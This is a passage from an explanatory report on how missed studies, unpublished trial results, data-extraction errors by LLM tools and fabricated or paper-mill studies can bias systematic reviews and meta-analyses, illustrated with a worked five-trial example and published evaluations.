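A loss is systematic when some kinds of study are more likely to be missed than others. It biases the estimate if those studies also tend to have different results. Abstracts are a likely cause, because authors tend to put their positive findings there. A trial might measure ten outcomes but name only the two that improved in its abstract. Someone who searches abstracts for one of the other eight won't find the trial, and a screener who reads the abstract may reject the trial in the mistaken belief that it didn't measure that outcome. *The strong focus on positive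 results in abstracts may cause bias* proposes measuring this bias as the difference between the pooled estimate from all the articles and the pooled estimate from only those whose abstracts report the result in question.

In the example, suppose each paper's abstract mentions the symptom scale only if the trial found a clear effect on it. Only trial A found one. A search for the scale would find A alone, and the review would report a benefit of 4 points (0.08 to 7.92) instead of 1. All five trials are published, and the other four contradict or weaken that conclusion. Models that apply criteria strictly to abstracts are especially prone to this error.

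Marshall and colleagues recalculated 2,512 Cochrane meta-analyses without the studies that a search shortcut would miss, such as those outside PubMed, older ones or smaller ones. The estimates changed, but not consistently for or against the treatment. This is good evidence that relying on PubMed alone doesn't usually bias results. It doesn't show whether relying on abstracts does, because the researchers assumed that a search would find every study in PubMed.

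### How often a missed study changes the answer

Defenders of quicker methods reply that missing a few studies, especially small ones, rarely changes a review's conclusion. Kusa, Zuccon and colleagues (2023), in *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation*, tested this by deleting publications at random from 32 Cochrane reviews with 824 outcomes in total. Deleting one publication per review changed 4.6% of the outcomes, and deleting five changed 24%, though almost any numerical difference counted as a change. With five deleted, only about eight outcomes (1%) switched direction, but another 80 could no longer be calculated because no data remained.

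The figures are low partly because a lost paper affects only the outcomes it reports, and about half of the outcomes in these reviews relied on just one or two studies. Trials also often appear in several papers, so a review can miss one paper and still have the trial's data. Deleting one publication per review left 92% of the publications but 97% of the studies.

Studies of real shortcuts also find few reversed conclusions. According to Kusa and colleagues, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues repeated the searches of 60 Cochrane reviews with fewer sources. Searching one database plus either a second database or reference lists led to the opposite conclusion in 2% of cases (0% to 9%). Weaker changes, such as a loss of certainty, were more common. Marshall and colleagues report that 8% to 27% of conclusions in that study were likely to change, depending on the shortcut.

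In *Performance of a Large Language Model in Screening Citations*, an LLM screened records for a clinical guideline with a sensitivity that ranged from 0.25 to 1.00. The researchers repeated the meta-analysis for one of the guideline's questions without the studies the model had missed, and the result was comparable. This offers some reassurance, but it comes from only one question.

The larger recalculation by Marshall and colleagues is less comforting. Using only studies in PubMed changed the odds ratio (a measure of relative effect) by at least 5%, or removed all the data, in 19% of meta-analyses. Statistical significance changed in 6.5%. Leaving out trials with fewer than 50 people changed the odds ratio by at least 5%, or removed all the data, in about 32%. The typical meta-analysis had only four studies, so each one mattered. Marshall and colleagues also cite a survey of 556 guideline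 developers and policymakers, who would typically accept a 10% risk of a wrong answer from a quicker review. By that standard, a PubMed-only search might be acceptable for some purposes, but many of the other shortcuts would not.

Missed studies can matter even more outside treatment trials. *Search methods for prognostic factor systematic reviews* examined four meta-analyses of factors that predict patient outcomes. Removing the studies that a focused search had missed changed two of them, one of which fell from ten studies to three. The other two stayed the same only because the missed studies had no data for them.

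The reply is strongest when a meta-analysis has many studies, its result is far from the line between benefit and no benefit, and the missing studies are small and have typical results. The five-trial example meets one of these conditions if it loses all three small trials. The estimate then falls to 0.5 (-0.89 to 1.89), but the conclusion doesn't change. Losing D alone changes the conclusion because D is large and the full result is close to the line. A reviewer can count the studies and see how close the result is to the line, but can't know the size or results of studies that the search never found.

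The reply also holds only if few studies are missing. The systems in MetaSyn and the models that Huotala and colleagues tested lost about half of the relevant studies or more. When Kusa and colleagues deleted ten publications per review, leaving an average of 45% of the publications, 40% of the outcomes changed. Nearly half of these had no data left, partly because the smallest reviews started with fewer than ten publications.

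## Trial results that were never published

Reporting bias is the distortion that arises when a study's results influence whether and how researchers publish them. A human reviewer or AI system that found and correctly read every published paper would still get the wrong answer.

Suppose the five-trial example has a sixth trial, F, with 200 patients per arm. Patients on the treatment did one point worse than those on placebo, and the company never published the result. F's weight is 1, so the total weight becomes 3.75 and the sum of the weighted results becomes 1.75. The pooled estimate falls from 1.0 to 0.47, with a confidence interval from -0.55 to 1.48. Neither version of the review finds a clear benefit, but the interval from the five published trials includes a benefit of two points and the interval from all six doesn't. That difference would matter a lot if two points were the smallest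 improvement patients would notice. I² rises from 0 to 22% when F is included, so leaving F out makes the evidence look more consistent than it is.

The simplest form of reporting bias is leaving a whole trial unpublished. A team can also publish a trial but leave out an outcome, or present a secondary outcome that improved as if it were the main one. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* examines another form, in which a negative trial appears only in an article that combines it with other trials. Journal articles can also leave out harms, so that a full account exists only in documents the company gave to regulators.

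### Antidepressants in the FDA's files

Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), specify the analysis in advance and later submit the results with the raw data. The FDA's files therefore show what the trials found before anyone chose what to publish. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared these files with the journal literature for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

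| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's judgement | Published as positive against the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94%) appeared positive, compared with 51% of the trials in the FDA's files. The average effect was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data.

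The paper's figures also show that the 51 published trials had an average effect of 0.37 in the FDA's data, so the missing trials account for about 0.06 of the gap. The other 0.04 comes from how the journals reported the published trials. For nine of the 11 trials presented as positive, the article omitted the result for the main outcome specified in advance. The other two articles included that result but gave more prominence to a more favourable one. An LLM that extracted every number from these articles correctly would have reproduced the bias.

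Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had held papers back or the journals had rejected them. They also excluded articles covering several trials, so some of the 23 trials they counted as unpublished may have appeared in pooled form. Reporting has since improved. In an update, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found that all 15 positive trials of newer antidepressants, but only seven of the 15 negative ones, had been published with conclusions that matched the FDA's.

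### Reboxetine and the missing list

Many European countries have approved the antidepressant reboxetine since 1997, but the United States rejected it. When Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) assessed the drug, it asked the manufacturer, Pfizer, for a list of all its trials, and Pfizer refused. In June 2009, IQWiG responded by publishing a statement titled *Pfizer conceals study data*. It had found at least 16 trials, nine of which lacked key information. IQWiG initially concluded that it could not meaningfully assess the drug, and Pfizer then released most of the missing data.

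Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues (2010), in *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression*, analysed 13 trials with 4,098 patients. Data on 74% of those patients had never been published. Adding them changed every main conclusion about how the drug compared with placebo and with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the most common antidepressants:

| Comparison | Published data | All data |
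|---|---|---|
| Benefit compared with placebo | Reboxetine better | No significant difference |
| Benefit compared with SSRIs | No significant difference | Reboxetine worse |
| Side effects compared with placebo | No significant difference | Reboxetine worse |

The published data overstated reboxetine's benefit over placebo by 99% to 115%. With all the data, the odds of at least one side effect were 2.14 times as high on reboxetine as on placebo (confidence interval 1.59 to 2.88). NICE, the UK's guideline body, had relied on published studies and concluded that reboxetine was "superior to placebo".

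The usual quality checks would not have helped, since most of the trials had a low risk of bias. Eyding and colleagues found no reboxetine trials when they searched trial registries, results databases and the websites of the European and US regulators. They knew more trials existed because earlier review articles had mentioned them. Searching could not have corrected the estimate until Pfizer released the data.

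### Oseltamivir and its clinical study reports

Governments stockpiled the flu drug oseltamivir, sold as Tamiflu, in case of a pandemic. *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (2014) used clinical study reports instead of journal articles. Companies write these detailed accounts of their trials for regulators, and they can run to thousands of pages. The reviewers obtained reports on 83 trials from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the manufacturer, Roche, and included 20 trials in their formal analysis.

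In adults, the drug shortened symptoms by 16.8 hours (8.4 to 25.1). It made no detectable difference to hospital admissions, although preventing them was a major reason for stockpiling it. It caused nausea in about one extra patient in 28 and vomiting in one in 22. In trials of prevention, psychiatric problems were about one percentage point more common among people taking the drug.

The reports also contained details that a journal article could easily leave out. Oseltamivir seemed to reduce pneumonia by one percentage point, but none of the reports described laboratory or diagnostic confirmation of the cases. In the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, the reduction was not statistically significant. An extraction table with a column headed "pneumonia" would not have shown how each trial diagnosed it.

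Researchers still disagreed about oseltamivir (Tamiflu) after gaining access to the reports, though they were now arguing about known data. *Study suggests Tamiflu reduces length of symptoms, complications, and hospital admissions*, from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, describes a later analysis. Among adults with laboratory-confirmed flu, 0.6% of those on oseltamivir went to hospital, compared with 1.7% on placebo. Chest infections that needed antibiotics also fell, from 8.7% to 4.9%. The 2014 review had included people who turned out not to have flu, and the later analysis found no benefit in those people. Including them is more useful to a doctor who prescribes on symptoms alone, while looking only at confirmed cases is more useful to a doctor who has a positive test.

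### Why funnel plots can reassure falsely

Reviewers can use statistical methods to infer missing trials from the published ones. A funnel plot, for example, shows each trial as a point, with its effect on one axis and its standard error on the other. Large trials should cluster near the pooled estimate and small ones should scatter more widely on both sides, forming an inverted funnel. If small trials with unwelcome results stay unpublished, one lower corner of the funnel is empty. But small trials may also have sicker patients or weaker methods, which can make the plot lopsided even if no trials are missing.

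Egger's test measures the asymmetry by fitting a line through the results, with the usual weights:

- effect = a + b × SE

If small and large trials agree on average, the slope b is close to zero. A positive b means smaller trials report larger benefits. Trim-and-fill also adjusts the estimate. It removes the most extreme trials from the crowded side of the plot, finds the centre of the rest, puts the removed trials back and adds an invented mirror image of each.

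In the five-trial example, the two large trials average 0.5 and the three small ones average 2.33. The slope is 1.83 with a p-value of 0.17, above even the lenient 0.10 threshold that reviewers often use for this test. An automated system would probably report no significant evidence of publication bias. With trial F included, the slope steepens to 2.33 and the p-value falls to 0.11. The funnel looks more symmetrical without F because F is large and these methods are designed to detect missing small trials.

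Trim-and-fill is equally unreliable here. Its standard version adds either no trials or two, depending on how the software ranks tied results, and gives an adjusted estimate of 1.0 or 0.56. The second estimate happens to be close to the true 0.47, but the method reaches it by adding two small trials that never took place.

The antidepressant trials can be used to test whether funnel plots reveal missing results, because the missing results are known. Trinquart, Chatellier and Ravaud (2012), in *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, drew funnel plots of the published trials for each of the 12 drugs. None looked lopsided, although 23 of the 74 trials were missing. One likely reason is that the unpublished trials were almost as large as the published ones, with medians of 146 and 153 patients. Another is that the plots for individual drugs had few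 points.

Statistical correction had mixed results. Trinquart and colleagues tried a regression similar in principle to Egger's test, and it cut the estimated effect of fluoxetine from 0.27 to 0.004, even though every fluoxetine trial had been published and the FDA's data gave 0.26. Their other method gave more weight to the kinds of trial that are less likely to be published. It brought the estimate for citalopram close to the FDA figure (0.25 against 0.24) but left the estimate for sertraline well above it (0.36 against 0.25). A reviewer without the FDA's data could not have known which corrections to trust.

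A common rule is to use statistical tests for publication bias only with at least ten studies, but the typical Cochrane meta-analysis has about four. Lin and Yeh's pipeline prints a funnel plot, Egger's test and trim-and-fill, with a warning when there are fewer than ten studies. The warning is useful, but readers may still take a non-significant result as evidence that no trials are missing, even though in a small meta-analysis it is very weak evidence either way. Software can add a paragraph reporting these tests to every review with almost no effort, including reviews for which nobody has searched a trial registry.

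### What AI tools search

Most AI review tools work mainly from the published record. Lin and Yeh's pipeline looks for full texts through Unpaywall, an index of free legal copies of papers, and a person has to find the rest. The benchmarks that developers use have a similar gap. MetaSyn, for example, consists of PubMed articles, so a system scores no higher for finding a trial whose results exist only in a registry.

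*Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the researchers' system with four others as of June 2026. According to its table, Elicit, DistillerSR, Rayyan and otto-SR do not support screening trial registries other than ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US one. This is weak evidence about the competitors, because some of the researchers work for the company HopeAI and the comparison favours their own product.

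The system starts from ClinicalTrials.gov instead of from papers. Several LLM agents read each registration and vote on whether the trial is eligible, and a person decides the cases they can't settle. In a test on about 2,200 lung cancer trials, versions built on three inexpensive models found 93% to 99.5% of the eligible trials and left 25 to 150 records for a person to decide. A single agent using one of those models, DeepSeek, found only 58%.

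The team then repeated a published meta-analysis of 29 trials in advanced bowel cancer. The agents screened 1,784 records and disagreed on 100, which people then settled. The system ended up with 17 eligible trials that the original review lacked. The paper cites publications for at least 12 of the 17, so the search mostly recovered published trials that the first review had missed or left out. This makes the result a weaker argument for searching registries. The system's extraction agents read the publications linked to each trial, so a trial without one would apparently be found but contribute no data.

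Seven of the original 29 trials weren't in ClinicalTrials.gov. Six dated from before 2007 and one took place in Japan. A review that searched only that registry would have missed almost a quarter of the original trials, so reviews have to search bibliographic databases as well as registries.

### How many results are still missing

The value of a registry search depends on how many trials post their results. A 2007 US law requires certain trials to do so, and it effectively came into force for results due after January 2018, according to the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*. Enforcement continues on a small scale. In October 2026 the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

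In Europe, only 48% of trials posted results within the legal time limit, according to Pkhakadze (2026) in *Key Finding*. The EMA's own figures, reported by Bruckner (2026) in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, show that fewer than 10% of trials with results due are still missing them. Both figures can be right if many sponsors post late, and deadline extensions, which outsiders can't easily see, may also explain part of the gap. The share of results still missing matters more to a reviewer, because a late result is much better than none. But Bruckner, who writes for the transparency campaign TranspariMED, adds that regulators don't appear to check whether the posted documents are complete, and that some lack basic outcome data.

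Reporting rates also vary widely by sponsor. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that, for French trials completed in 2021, registries had results within three years for 69% of private-sector trials but only 21% of public-sector ones. Publicly funded researchers may have published some of the missing results in journals. Results seem to be published more often for studies that the FDA requires, or agrees on with the company, when it approves a drug. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, from the regulatory association RAPS, describes research that found published results for the vast majority of completed studies of this kind.

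These laws and figures mostly concern recent trials, but many reviews pool evidence from several decades. The reboxetine trials would still be hard to find if Pfizer had kept them private.

### Faster reviews of an incomplete record

Automation could make reporting bias worse. A pipeline that searches only journals can update a review every month, and each update will repeat the same bias with a narrower confidence interval as more published data is added. Suppose trials A to E were each four times as large, with the same results. The pooled estimate would still be 1.0 and no more accurate, but its interval would run from 0.41 to 1.59, and the review would report a clear benefit.

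On the other hand, LLMs could reduce the labour that keeps thorough searches from being routine. For *The safety and efficacy of vortioxetine for acute treatment*, Meeker, Herink and colleagues (2015) searched ClinicalTrials.gov and the FDA's drug database as well as the journals, and three of their 11 eligible antidepressant trials were unpublished. To match FDA trials to articles, Turner and colleagues had to compare drug names, doses, sample sizes, durations and investigators, then write to the companies about trials they couldn't match. An LLM could plausibly do most of the comparison, and could also search long regulatory files for outcomes that the articles omit. Ren and colleagues have shown that the first step, screening the registry, is feasible in cancer research, but they did not test regulatory files or clinical study reports.

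The optimistic case is convincing for recent drug trials, because many of their results are in public databases by law, though current tools tend not to use them. The case is much weaker for older trials and for research outside medicine, where there may be no register to search. Access can also depend on someone refusing to accept an incomplete record. IQWiG declined to assess reboxetine while data on almost two-thirds of the patients were unavailable, and Pfizer changed its mind after that refusal. A pipeline built to finish every review would have pooled the published trials and reported that reboxetine works.

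## Numbers extracted wrongly from papers

A review that includes every trial can still get the wrong answer if the person or AI system extracting the data copies a number incorrectly. Each row of the table below changes one entry in the five-trial example and pools the trials again with the fixed-effect method. The correct result is 1.0 (-0.18 to 2.18), with an I² of 0.

| Type of error | Example | Pooled estimate (95% confidence interval) | I² |
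|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Trial D's result appears only in a figure, and the model leaves it out | 1.57 (0.09 to 3.05) | 0% |
| Wrong arm or time point | The review needs results at 12 weeks, but the model copies trial B's four-week benefit of 3 points | 1.73 (0.55 to 2.91) | 34% |
| Wrong analysis population | The model copies trial D's per-protocol benefit of 1 point instead of its intention-to-treat result of 0 | 1.36 (0.18 to 2.55) | 0% |
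| Reversed direction | Lower scores are better in trial A, and the model enters its benefit of 4 points as a harm | 0.27 (-0.91 to 1.45) | 34% |
| Standard error read as standard deviation | The model enters trial A's standard error, 1.41, as its standard deviation | 3.45 (2.94 to 3.96) | 83% |
| Real number attached to the wrong outcome | The model enters trial D's 3-point gain in quality of life as its symptom result | 2.09 (0.91 to 3.27) | 0% |
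| Invented value | Trial C's paper omits the standard deviation, and the model makes up 5 when the true value is 10 | 1.21 (0.17 to 2.26) | 2% |

Six of these seven errors would lead the review to report a clear benefit. The examples were chosen to be troublesome, and many real errors would barely change the estimate or would lower it. I² would rarely reveal the error. Cochrane's rough guide treats values up to 40% as possibly unimportant, and only the standard-error mistake produces a higher value. Looking up each number in the paper wouldn't help much either, because five of the wrong entries do appear there and an omission leaves no number to look up.

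Omission is probably the most common extraction error. Models from early 2025 were usually right when they gave a number, but they missed many of the statistical results that a meta-analysis needs, in some cases more than half. Caponio and Adamo (2026), in *Accuracy of LLMs to retrieve numeric data for meta-analysis in dentistry*, found that models extracted single numbers very accurately but left out too much from full papers to be used without supervision.

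### A standard error read as a standard deviation

The standard error (SE) of a mean is the standard deviation (SD) divided by √n, so it shrinks as the trial grows. Papers report either one after the mean, often with a ± sign, and sometimes identify which it is only in a footnote.

Trial A has 50 patients per arm and an SD of 10, so the SE of each arm's mean is 10/√50, or 1.41. If an LLM enters 1.41 as the SD, the software calculates:

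- SE of the difference = √(1.41²/50 + 1.41²/50) = 0.283, instead of 2
- weight = 1/0.283² = 12.5, instead of 0.25
- share of the total weight = 12.5/15 = 83%, instead of 9%
- pooled estimate = 51.75/15 = 3.45, instead of 1.0

The weight rises 50-fold because each arm has 50 patients. The review now reports a large and very precise benefit, with an interval from 2.94 to 3.96, and almost all of it comes from one small trial.

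A random-effects model reduces the error's effect. It estimates τ² at 4.4 and cuts trial A's share of the weight to 27%. The pooled estimate is then about 1.7 (-0.4 to 3.9), which again shows no clear benefit, but it is still about 70% too high and its interval is almost twice as wide as it should be.

This version of the mistake leaves clues. I² is 83%, which Cochrane's guide classes as considerable, and trial A's interval (3.45 to 4.55) is much narrower than those of trials four times its size. When trial results differ this much, Cochrane's first advice is to check the data again, and it gives this mix-up as an example. But a high I² is common in correct reviews too. The expert review of LLM persuasion had one of 76%. Cochrane also warns that people often quote the pooled estimate and its interval without any measure of how much the trial results differ.

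I² gives no clue to the error if the affected trial's result is consistent with the others. Suppose the LLM makes the same mistake with trial E, whose result of 1 equals the correct pooled estimate. The estimate stays at 1.0, I² stays at 0, and the random-effects and fixed-effect models still give the same result. But the interval shrinks to 0.49 to 1.51, so the review reports a clear benefit.

The mix-up also changes the size of the effect when reviewers express differences in SDs, as they do when trials use different scales. Trial A's standardised difference should be 4/10, or 0.4, but dividing by 1.41 gives 2.8. Such implausibly large values are a sign of the error. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, which examined the 20 most-cited meta-analyses in strength and conditioning research, traced 60% of the standardised differences above 3.0 to this mistake.

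People confused standard errors with standard deviations before LLMs existed. *The Standard Error/Standard Deviation Mix-Up* (Sandercock, 2024) cites a review in which this was the most common statistical error. It doesn't always matter much. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes a check of 42 Cochrane reviews in which data-handling errors, including this one, changed the pooled results but none of the conclusions.

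### Numbers separated from their meaning

An LLM can find the right numbers but misidentify what they measure. Tan and D'Souza (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, using GPT-5.2 and an open-weight model, Qwen3-VL, on 52 papers from five fields, including medicine, agriculture and social science. The papers reported associations between variables, such as compassion and burnout, rather than comparisons of treatments.

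The easiest tasks required the models to extract one property of a study, such as its country. Harder tasks required several items that belong together. The hardest required every result in six parts: the paper, the predictor, the outcome, the statistical method, the effect size and any conditions that applied. The table gives average F1 scores for the two models across two ways of supplying the papers, one at a time or a whole field at once.

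| What the model had to extract | F1 |
|---|---|
| Country of the study | 0.72 |
| Sample size | 0.70 |
| All the variables | 0.44 |
| Pairs of predictor and outcome | 0.26 |
| Pairs with their statistical method | 0.21 |
| Full six-part results | 0.00 |

Many of the wrong answers contained correct pieces in the wrong arrangement. In the tasks that involved pairs, 15.5% of the wrong answers (688 of 4,430) had the predictor and outcome swapped. This matters more for a regression coefficient, which usually changes when the two are reversed, than for a simple correlation, which doesn't.

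Another common error was to attach a real pair of variables to the wrong analysis. When the AI models read one paper at a time, this accounted for 21.6% of the wrong answers (518 of 2,403) in the two hardest tasks. It happened most often in papers that used the same variables in several tables or statistical models. For example, a paper might report the link between compassion and burnout first on its own and then after adjusting for age. An AI model could copy both coefficients correctly but swap their labels.

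Small errors also made simple calculations wrong. Tan and D'Souza asked the models to count the studies with more than 100 participants, and the count was right only 20% of the time. Missing one study is enough to make a count wrong, and usually a mean too. The models also did worse when given all of a field's papers at once. Qwen3-VL's overall F1 fell from 0.35 to 0.18, and GPT-5.2's fell from 0.28 to 0.24.

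The score of 0.00 probably overstates the failure. An answer earned credit only if every part matched, so a correct effect size with one wrong condition scored the same as an invented result. One person prepared the reference standard without an independent check, and an LLM judged the near matches. The models had no tools, so they couldn't search a paper again or run code to check their work.

For the same six-part task, the paper also reports an average recall of 0.45 in papers with one to five results and 0.32 in papers with 31 or more. Those figures are hard to reconcile with an F1 of 0.00, unless they come from a looser matching rule. The steady fall in scores as the tasks get harder is therefore better evidence than the zero. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and newer models may do better.

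### One pass or several agents

In July 2026, Ren and colleagues published a test of their extraction system on IPSOS, a lung cancer trial that compared the drug atezolizumab with chemotherapy. They first gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the paper and its supplements and asked for a table of results in one pass. The table needed 12 rows, one for each of the two treatment arms in all patients and in each of five groups defined by PD-L1, a protein that helps predict who will respond to the drug.

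Of the 12 rows, eight contained at least one error, two were missing, and the two for all patients were correct. In two of the PD-L1 groups, the model swapped the median survival times of the two arms, so the treatment with longer survival appeared worse. All four survival times were real results from the trial.

A multi-agent version that used the same model got every row right. It works in three steps:

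1. Three agents search the trial's papers for the names of treatments, patient groups and outcomes. Another agent merges different names for the same thing and sets up an empty table.
2. An extraction agent fills in the table, then rereads the source and corrects its entries over several rounds.
3. For each cell, the software gives the agent only the passages, tables and figures that relate to it.

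The first step may matter most, because it turns a request for all the results into a list of specific cells to fill. This comparison is only one run on one trial, which the system's developers chose to illustrate the problem. It shows that a strong model can fail badly in a single pass, but not how often.

The system also gives each entry a confidence flag. An entry gets a high flag if every round produced the same value, the source clearly matched the requested patients and the agent didn't have to calculate anything. It gets a medium flag if at least half of the rounds, but not all, agreed, or if matching the patients took some inference. It gets a low flag if most rounds disagreed or the source was missing or hard to interpret. The flags therefore mostly measure consistency, and an error the model repeats in every round can get a high flag.

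Ren and colleagues tested the flags on 30 cancer trials, using three cheaper models together. They counted an entry as correct only if the estimate and both confidence limits exactly matched the paper.

| Confidence flag | Entries | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| High | 741 | 670 (90%) |
| Medium | 29 | 12 (41%) |
| Low | 34 | 8 (24%) |

Entries flagged as low-confidence were about eight times as likely to be wrong as those flagged as high-confidence. But so many entries were flagged as high-confidence that they accounted for 71 of the 114 wrong entries. A team that checked only the entries flagged as medium- or low-confidence would have missed 62% of the errors.

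The system therefore also flags high-confidence entries that come from a blurry figure or from papers with conflicting versions of a result. These problems accounted for 50 of the 71 high-confidence errors. If people corrected those 50 and any errors in the medium- and low-confidence entries, 783 of the 804 entries (97%) would be right. The other 21 would remain as silent errors, because the model gave the same wrong value each time and the system did not flag them.

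A multi-agent system doesn't always extract data better than a single prompt. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (Lu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared a single prompt, a two-step workflow and a multi-agent system on 90 papers about intercropping (growing two crops together), using six open-weight models for each method. The single prompt scored best with every model, but its best average was only 0.577 on a version of F1 that gives partial credit for near matches.

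Part of the gap arose because the more complex methods often produced no output. Among papers for which all three methods produced output, the single prompt was best with four of the six models. Lu and colleagues also examined eight papers by hand. The multi-agent system had found 15 records in a paper that contained two, and none in two other papers. It could also carry mistakes from its first draft into later steps. The two-step workflow sometimes lost context when it cut a paper down to tagged passages.

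Lu and colleagues used 90 papers instead of one, but their models were smaller and their papers were less standardised than cancer trials. An intercropping paper may report several sites, seasons and fertiliser levels, and each mixture must be matched with its two crops grown alone. The two studies are compatible if extra agents help when they return to the source paper with a well-defined question, and do harm when they mainly work from each other's output.

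### Why some tests report over 90% accuracy

Other recent tests found much higher accuracy. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested models on 18 papers about how calcium binds to troponin, a muscle protein. The three best models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 92.6% accuracy, and four others averaged 86.4%. The researchers ran each extraction five times and found that even the best models were inconsistent, so a single run could misrepresent a model's performance.

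That test covered seven specified items per paper, such as the species, the temperature and two measures of binding strength. Preset fields like these specify what to look for and how many answers to give. Listing every result is harder because the model must also determine how many results there are and match each one to the right group, time and analysis. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026), which covers 536 models of COVID-19, LLMs were also more accurate on fields with one correct option than on fields with several.

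High averages can also hide weak scores on the numbers that a meta-analysis pools. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, ChatGPT-4o got 82% of background items right but only 64% of outcome data. *EviStreams* (2026) tested newer models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. On its set of ibuprofen studies, these models had F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.94 for patient characteristics and 0.75 to 0.80 for outcomes. On a set about gum disease, however, they scored about as well on outcomes as on patient characteristics.

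Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, provide the clearest evidence that the choice of test matters, because they used one system on different reviews. They developed it on 290 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, then tested it on five new trials from the same field:

| Model | Numeric items correct | Text items correct |
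|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.4% | 68.8% |
| o3 | 74.2% | 81.7% |

Both models extracted numbers less accurately than text. The newer model, o3, did better on both, but the gap between numbers and text barely narrowed. These scores may slightly understate the models' accuracy, because the human reviewers had obtained some of the reference data directly from the trials' authors.

With GPT-4o, the same system reached 96.3% on ten psoriasis trials with 16 preset items each, up from 84.4% when the model extracted all the items at once. In that first attempt, it got the number of patients randomised right in all ten trials, but the number analysed right in only two. This is a serious error for a meta-analysis because the number analysed helps determine a trial's weight. When the researchers asked for four items at a time, the model got the number analysed right in nine trials.

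In the insomnia trials, asking for four items at a time had the opposite effect, cutting accuracy on numeric items from 72% to 55%. The model supplied a value for about 97% of the items that the human reviewers had left blank, compared with about 30% when it extracted everything at once. Some of those values may have been real numbers that the review didn't need, and others may have been made up. The psoriasis trials had few blanks, so filling them in barely reduced accuracy there. A test with so few blanks can't show whether a model will leave a field empty when it should.

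### Effects on the review's conclusion

Lu and colleagues also used the extracted data to repeat the original meta-analysis, which tested whether crop mixtures use land more efficiently when the two crops' growing periods overlap less. Overlap is scored from 0 (complete) to 1 (none). Efficiency is the amount of land the crops would need, if grown separately, to match the yield of one unit of mixed land. In the human-extracted data, efficiency was 0.290 (0.166 to 0.413) higher with no overlap than with complete overlap.

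With all six models, the single-prompt data gave a positive relationship, and five of the six intervals excluded zero, but the estimates were generally too large. The closest estimate, 0.295, was almost exactly right, but its interval included zero, so a review using those data would have found no clear relationship. Lu and colleagues conclude that the extracted data are good enough to explore a question but not to replace human data when the size of an effect matters.

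Getting the direction right is also fairly easy when the true effect is as clear as this one. A correct direction would be of little use in the five-trial example, where the question is whether there is any benefit at all. Most of the errors in the first table produce a false conclusion without changing the direction.

Huang and Lin had better results with their pipeline, LUMEN. For selected outcomes in two reviews, all of its pooled estimates had the same direction as the published ones. In one of the reviews, the hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events such as deaths occur in two groups, were within 1% of the published values. This may be partly because trial papers usually give a hazard ratio with its confidence interval, which can be pooled directly. For means and SDs, the model has to find up to six numbers per trial, match them to the right arms and time point, and work out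 whether the figure after each ± sign is an SD or an SE.

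## Fabricated and paper-mill studies counted as evidence

Extracting a number correctly doesn't help if the number is false. Suppose we add a sixth trial, G, to the five-trial example. Its paper reports 200 patients per arm and a benefit of 4 points, but someone invented every patient. Trial G has a weight of 1, so the total weight becomes 3.75 and the weighted results add up to 6.75. The pooled estimate rises from 1.0 to 1.8, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 2.81, so the review reports a clear benefit.

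A random-effects model leads to the same conclusion, with an estimate of 1.88 (0.34 to 3.43). The Hartung-Knapp adjustment, which many statisticians prefer for small meta-analyses, widens the interval to 0.05 to 3.72, but the interval still excludes zero.

The only clue to the fabrication is that I² rises from 0 to 50%, because trial G's result differs from those of the two other large trials, B and D. A more cautious fabricator could avoid this by claiming a benefit of 2 points instead of 4. I² would then be 0, and the review would still report a clear benefit, with a pooled estimate of 1.27 (0.25 to 2.28).

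### Kinds of untrustworthy study

Worthless studies can enter a review through paper mills as well as through invented patients. Paper mills are businesses that sell fabricated or formulaic papers, or authorship on them. Some of their papers contain no real data. Others use real data from public health surveys, which gives a paper "instant credibility", according to *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science*.

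| Kind of study | What is wrong with it | Are the data real? | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated trial | Someone invented patients or results | No, or only partly | The patient-level file, impossible numbers |
| Paper-mill product | A business wrote the paper and sold the authorship | Sometimes | Reused text or images, authors who have never worked together |
| Formulaic analysis of a public dataset | It reports one link out of the many that researchers could have tested | Yes | A search for near-identical papers, a reanalysis of the full dataset |
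| Retracted paper still in circulation | The journal has withdrawn it, but reviewers still pool it | Depends on the reason for retraction | A retraction database |

A single paper can belong in several rows. A paper mill may invent a trial, for example, and the journal may later retract it.

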